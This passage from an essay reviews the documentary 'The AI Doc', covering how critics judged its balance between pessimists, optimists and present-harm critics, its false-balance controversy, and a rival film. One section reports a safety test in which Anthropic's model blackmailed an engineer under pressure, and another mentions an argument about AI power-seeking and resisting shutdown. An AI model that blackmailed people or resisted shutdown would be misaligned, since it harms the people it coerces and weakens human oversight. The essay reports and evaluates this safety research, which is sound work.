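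But that last point weakens the defence. If the executives already say such things in public, the soft approach doesn't deserve much credit for getting them to say so again. "That is impossible" is a good moment, and a hostile interviewer might not have got it. But questions about money need no technical training. Roher could have asked Altman which release he had delayed for safety and what it cost, or asked Amodei what law he would accept if it halved his company's revenue. The team also knew how to provoke people. Tremper told Harris that one of his favourite parts of the shoot was saying things he knew would upset Harris, because Harris replied with such precise rebuttals.

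### The false ending and the call to action

Roher gets no reassurance from the company heads but some from his family. His grandfather was deported to Auschwitz at 14, was the only one in his family to survive, and built a new life in Canada. The film then seems about to end on a montage of babies, which the critic for Reviews on Reels took as showing how people have survived earlier turning points. thezvi liked this false ending and wondered whether Roher had considered stopping there.

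The film then tells viewers to call their member of Congress, press for an international treaty to solve the coordination problem, and follow a link to take further action. Kwan says this fourth act also lists ways to engage with AI in everyday life. Reviews on Reels summarizes the message as holding those at the top accountable, and calls it too blunt and generic for the subject but perhaps the most practical one available. TheWrap was harsher, comparing the conclusion to the end of a *South Park* episode, where both sides have problems and everyone just has to do their best.

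The Center for Humane Technology makes more specific proposals in the campaign it attached to the film. It wants companies to test AI products before release, be responsible for proving them safe, and face the same liability as drug and car makers. It opposes AI designed to seem human and calls on governments to agree on international limits. None of its seven principles mentions superintelligence or extinction. Several, such as those on work, personal data and the balance of power, are close to what the present-harm critics want, although the campaign's listed allies include two organisations run by risk pessimists, Palisade Research and the Center for AI Safety.

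The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that any of this will matter, because "the national security establishment" will go on making the final decisions. thezvi replies that this attitude is partly self-fulfilling. Roher offers a counterexample in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, where he credits public condemnation for OpenAI's decision to close its video app Sora, though the site's own reviewer thought the app's expense might have been the reason. Tremper's example is that a million and a half people cancelled paid ChatGPT subscriptions after OpenAI took over military contracts from Anthropic, and that Altman then reversed course, "at least verbally". Customers can evidently hurt a product, but they have much less influence over a model that a company is still training and hasn't released.

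### What they have said since

Altman and other company heads briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI in September 2026. On 29 September, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg were among the executives who joined President Trump at the White House as he announced voluntary safety standards. Between September and November, Amodei and Altman also publicly proposed ways to pace AI development. These proposals assume that the pace can be controlled, which is quite different from telling Roher that the train won't stop.

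In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview published by Goodman (2026), Gebru said that the companies advertise their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable they are. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In her view, the companies want to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Voluntary standards fit her description well, because a company can abandon them when they become expensive. Her account of the companies' motives doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since Yudkowsky also warns of it and wants governments to ban what these companies are trying to build.

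Roher hasn't found the company heads more comforting with time. "They don't know themselves," he told Engadget after the film opened. In October he told Democracy Now! that he was struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned while making the film.

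## Which views did reviewers and interviewees say got too much or too little room?

Most critics liked the film. On Rotten Tomatoes, 89% of the first 53 reviews were favourable, and by 21 October 2026 the figure was 86% of 57, with an average rating of 7.4 out of 10. The site's summary of reviews calls the film "a balanced inquiry". Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, had it at 65 out of 100 in April, based on five positive reviews, four mixed and one negative. The Rotten Tomatoes percentage can be higher because it counts a lukewarm recommendation the same as a rave.

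Many of the critics who complained thought the film gave someone too much or too little time, but they disagreed about who. They didn't time the speakers, so their claims are impressions. Vincent, who reviews films on her own site, thinks Roher's personal preferences decided who took part and for how long. Short appearances are normal in this film, since 104 minutes shared equally among 35 interviewees would be just under three minutes each, even before subtracting time for Roher's family, the animation and the archive clips.

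### The present-harm critics

Engadget's reviewer wanted to hear more from Timnit Gebru, whose argument the film leaves undeveloped. She is one of five critics in the film focused on AI's present harms, compared with six risk pessimists and six technology optimists. But the pessimists and the optimists each get their own section, while the critics share theirs with the reused clips that Muldowney and Bender complained about.

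In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, a review for The Verge that techyes reposted, Pulliam-Moore (2026) thought the film hurried through this third part. For example, he thinks it should have put more emphasis on the badly paid workers who process training data. thezvi was content with the coverage of present harms, but only because the film had dealt with extinction first.

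Emily Bender and Muldowney call the film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". In their view, both camps are talking about imaginary machines and disagree only about whether those machines will be good for people, so a film that alternates between them presents one position twice. Giving Bender more screen time would not resolve this objection. Alix Dunn made the same criticism on Computer Says Maybe, borrowing the scholar Ruha Benjamin's phrase "two sides of the same Bitcoin". Dunn said that alternating between the two camps leaves no room for people who question AI or want to reject it.

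The critics have a point that viewers who hear only about whether superintelligence will save or kill them may never ask whether it is coming at all. But a premise isn't false just because two opposed camps share it, and these camps still have a large disagreement. Yudkowsky's institute wants governments to ban superintelligence, while Verdon wants companies to build it faster. To show that the film wasted its time on both, the critics need an argument that superintelligence isn't coming. That argument gets harder to make as AI completes longer tasks.

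Bender also heard a Sundance programmer introduce the film as having "a strong sense of informational integrity", a description she and Muldowney thought could hardly be more wrong. They don't say what she told Roher in her interview or what the editors left out, so readers can't tell whether the film misrepresented her or just included her alongside people she considers unhinged.

Gebru regrets taking part. A forum thread about the film, *Full doc title*, quotes her as saying the filmmakers sprinkle sceptics in "like chocolate chips to perform ethics". Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Criticizes AI Documentary Featuring Eugenics Promoter* (2026) dates her post to 19 February, five weeks before the film opened in cinemas. The article doesn't name the documentary, but the complaint matches. According to the thread, she also called Yudkowsky a cult leader. She objects to the people she appeared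 alongside, so a longer interview would not have satisfied her. Roher could have met that objection only by dropping Yudkowsky, which would have left one of the best-known positions in the debate out of the film.

### Too much for both extremes

Pulliam-Moore complains that the film gives the pessimists and accelerationists so much time, and challenges them so little, that its first half resembles an overlong advertisement for AI. TheWrap objects that each side speaks at length "unchallenged", so that even the order in which they appear can become a problem. Screen Daily thinks Roher accepts whatever he hears, and that the film's "so-called fairness" leaves it without a perspective.

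"Unchallenged" is truer of the pessimists, since they reply to the optimists and no optimist seems to reply to them. The editing also helps the pessimists, at least on the surface, by cutting to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* when an interviewee predicts a robot uprising. thezvi shares the pessimists' fear but would have put less emphasis on weapons and physical destruction. His concern is reasonable, because Jeffrey Ladish's argument about power and shutdown doesn't depend on robots, and viewers who associate it with killer machines may find it easier to dismiss.

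Roher explained his restraint by telling the Associated Press, in a story Sentinel Colorado carried, that the film makes him "sort of a proxy for everyone". He described it to Engadget as a "first date" with AI, where he would hear about the benefits and the harms, and said he rejects a "binary" choice between apocalypse and unvarnished optimism. Silverstein writes that he and Tyrell "don't referee these contradictions so much as sit inside them". *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on RogerEbert.com, calls this approach the best thing about the film because it starts a conversation instead of announcing a conclusion. TheWrap calls the same approach a polite way to abdicate responsibility.

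Roher has good reasons for leaving the forecast open. Nobody knows what the world will be like when his son is grown, and a director with no technical training has little basis for choosing among the predictions. Those are much weaker reasons for letting factual claims pass without comment. A researcher can look up whether an experiment happened the way a speaker describes it, and one line of narration could have told the audience what they found.

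The film takes a position by the end, which readers of Bender, Dunn or TheWrap might not expect. Focus Features promises AI "from everyone's point of view", but the closing call to action is close to what Harris wants.

### Did the pessimists deserve equal standing?

The most detailed criticism is Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. False balance means giving two positions equal weight when one has less evidence or expertise behind it. As an example, she says the film places Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

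It is a poor example because Li appears only in archive footage, and Weiss-Blatt's list of "doomer" voices omits another worried interviewee, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The main optimists are Peter Diamandis, who founded a prize organisation, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs a start-up. If Roher had allocated screen time by scientific standing, the worried side might well have received more.

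Weiss-Blatt is more persuasive about what the film leaves out. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. The Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. The grant matters most because the film presents Harris, who co-founded the Center, as standing between the camps. Viewers should know about it for the same reason they should know what the company heads stand to earn, though it doesn't make him wrong.

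She also lists three claims that she calls misleading or false, and they don't all fail in the same way.

**The blackmail test.** Roher asks whether anybody taught Anthropic's model to blackmail an engineer, and Ladish says it learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before blackmail became its default response. Both statements can be true, because the researchers rewrote the scenario without retraining the model. Ladish answered Roher's question, but viewers needed to hear about the hundreds of prompts to judge how readily a model resorts to blackmail.

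Leahy says there is more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false and lists laws that already apply to AI, including consumer protection, employment, privacy and civil rights law. But Leahy's claim is a fair criticism of the United States, because most of these laws apply to sandwich shops too. A shop usually also needs a permit and has to pass hygiene inspections, whereas no American law required a comparable permit to train or release an AI model when the film opened. The claim is too sweeping for the world as a whole. The European Union's AI Act is a better counterexample than the laws Weiss-Blatt lists, since it puts duties specifically on the developers of general-purpose models.

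Karen Hao warns that people are "potentially" at risk of running out of drinking water because of data centres. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She adds that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while golf courses there used 29 billion. The data centres used about 3% as much as the golf courses, which makes a general water crisis caused by AI look unlikely. A county total can't rule out a shortage in one town with a weak supply, but Hao needed to name a place for her claim to be worth making. Weiss-Blatt also gives the assurance that most of the water returns to its source, which isn't true for data centres that cool by evaporation.

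Hao is a critic of AI's present harms, so following Weiss-Blatt's advice would have made the film harder on the group that Engadget and Pulliam-Moore wanted to hear more from. These reviewers judge balance by different standards. Weiss-Blatt goes by expertise and evidence, while Pulliam-Moore wants a primer on how AI already affects people's lives, which would favour whoever knows most about those effects.

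The charge of false balance is strongest on settled questions, where the evidence supports only one side. Eminent computer scientists disagree about whether superintelligence would kill people, so that question is not settled. Roher's film would be better if it included a good survey of AI researchers, to show the audience how common the fear of catastrophe is in the field. Such a survey could help decide how to divide time between Yudkowsky and Diamandis. It would not settle how much time Hao should have, because AI researchers are not the obvious people to ask about wages, water or the law.

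### The missing artists

TheWrap, Screen Daily and Pulliam-Moore noticed that the film barely covers AI's effects on artists and film workers. Pulliam-Moore adds that the film depends on handmade work. Roher's drawings and paintings appear throughout, and a Toronto studio, Stop Motion Department, produced the animated sequences.

This complaint is easier to check than the others because it doesn't require estimating screen time. The cast list has executives, computer scientists, campaigners, academics and reporters, but nobody appears as an illustrator, actor, screenwriter or animator. Ignorance doesn't explain the omission, since Tremper and Tyrell talk readily about artists' consent and pay when interviewers ask.

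The gap extends beyond the arts. No one was interviewed as a data worker or as someone who has lost a job to AI, and the two people on the list whom AI has directly harmed appear only in archive footage. Roher asked experts what AI would do to people like his son, but he could also have interviewed people about what it had already done to them, some of whom would have been far easier to get than Altman.

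### Praise from opposite sides

People on opposing sides of the AI debate praised the film. According to thezvi, Verdon, the accelerationist, called it good and "pretty balanced in the end". Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, also recommended it. Bensinger and Beckeck (2026), in *“The AI Doc” is coming out March 26*, called the movie "excellent" and urged readers of the forum LessWrong to buy tickets for the opening weekend. Tyler Cowen, an economist who belongs to neither camp, found it "better and smarter than I was expecting" and liked that intelligent people could present various sides.

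thezvi's explanation is that the film gave both sides what they most wanted, which is possible because they want different things and agree on a good deal. The pessimists wanted the public to hear that AI could kill everyone, and the optimists wanted a chance to describe the future they hope for.

Verdon and Bensinger both praised the film, which is a reason to trust its treatment of the optimists and the pessimists. An accelerationist would have complained loudly if Roher had made his side look foolish. But their praise doesn't answer Bender's charge that the film gave those two groups the most prominent places and left everyone else with what remained. If she is right, we should expect Verdon and Bensinger to be pleased and Gebru to be furious, as they were.

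Bensinger and Beckeck also have a practical reason for their enthusiasm. They report that MIRI staff rank the film with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, as a way to alert policymakers and the public to the danger. They say MIRI had no part in the production, although the filmmakers interviewed two of its staff. Only Yudkowsky is on the cast list, so the filmmakers seem to have cut the other interview. The film helps their cause, which doesn't make their praise insincere, but Weiss-Blatt could quote that praise in support of her own case.

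### A film with a different set of experts

Bender recommends another documentary from the same festival, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, in which she also appears. It runs for 110 minutes and has interviews with over 40 experts, according to Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*. The magazine *Documentary* describes it as self-funded and made from Zoom interviews with historians, scholars, computer scientists and human rights activists.

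Veatch told Dunn that it began when OpenAI invited her to join a group of artists testing its video generator, Sora. She said the women it generated kept losing their clothes, and it gave darker skin to people in jobs associated with manual labour. When another artist uploaded a selfie to generate a scene of herself in a gallery, Sora kept her braids and outfit but repeatedly turned her skin white. Veatch wrote to OpenAI several times. She says someone there eventually told her that the engineers didn't take social issues seriously, and referred her to an outside diversity specialist.

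She then started reading, and one of the first things she found was "Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical of language models that Bender and Gebru co-wrote. She emailed Bender, then followed footnotes from one author to the next and interviewed those who replied. She was struck that "everybody's telling the same story or telling pieces of the same story".

The agreement among Veatch's interviewees is less surprising than she found it, because authors tend to cite people they agree with, and searching a critical paper's footnotes will mostly turn up more critics. Tremper's chain of contacts had a similar weakness, but he was at least trying to find people who disagreed. Veatch's cast can explain one position in depth, and she doesn't claim to be holding a debate.

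Much of Veatch's film is about history. In Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, an interviewee explains that statistical models by Karl Pearson and others, some of which underlie today's machine learning, "emerged specifically out of eugenics". The film also shows William Shockley, who helped to bring the silicon industry to California, proposing on television to pay people to be sterilised. Inverse reviewed the two documentaries together and considers the eugenics argument Veatch's most original contribution, but thinks her essay style limits it. The reviewer found *The AI Doc* too naive at first but came round to it as Roher's own views changed.

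Bender prefers *Ghost in the Machine* for its research and historical depth, which Roher's film lacks. But people can use a method without sharing its inventors' motives, so Pearson's beliefs about race are weak evidence of what a chatbot will do. Veatch's experience with Sora is better evidence, because it concerns a product that OpenAI was about to sell and a fault that its own testers had reported. Roher could have asked Altman about that kind of problem when he interviewed him.
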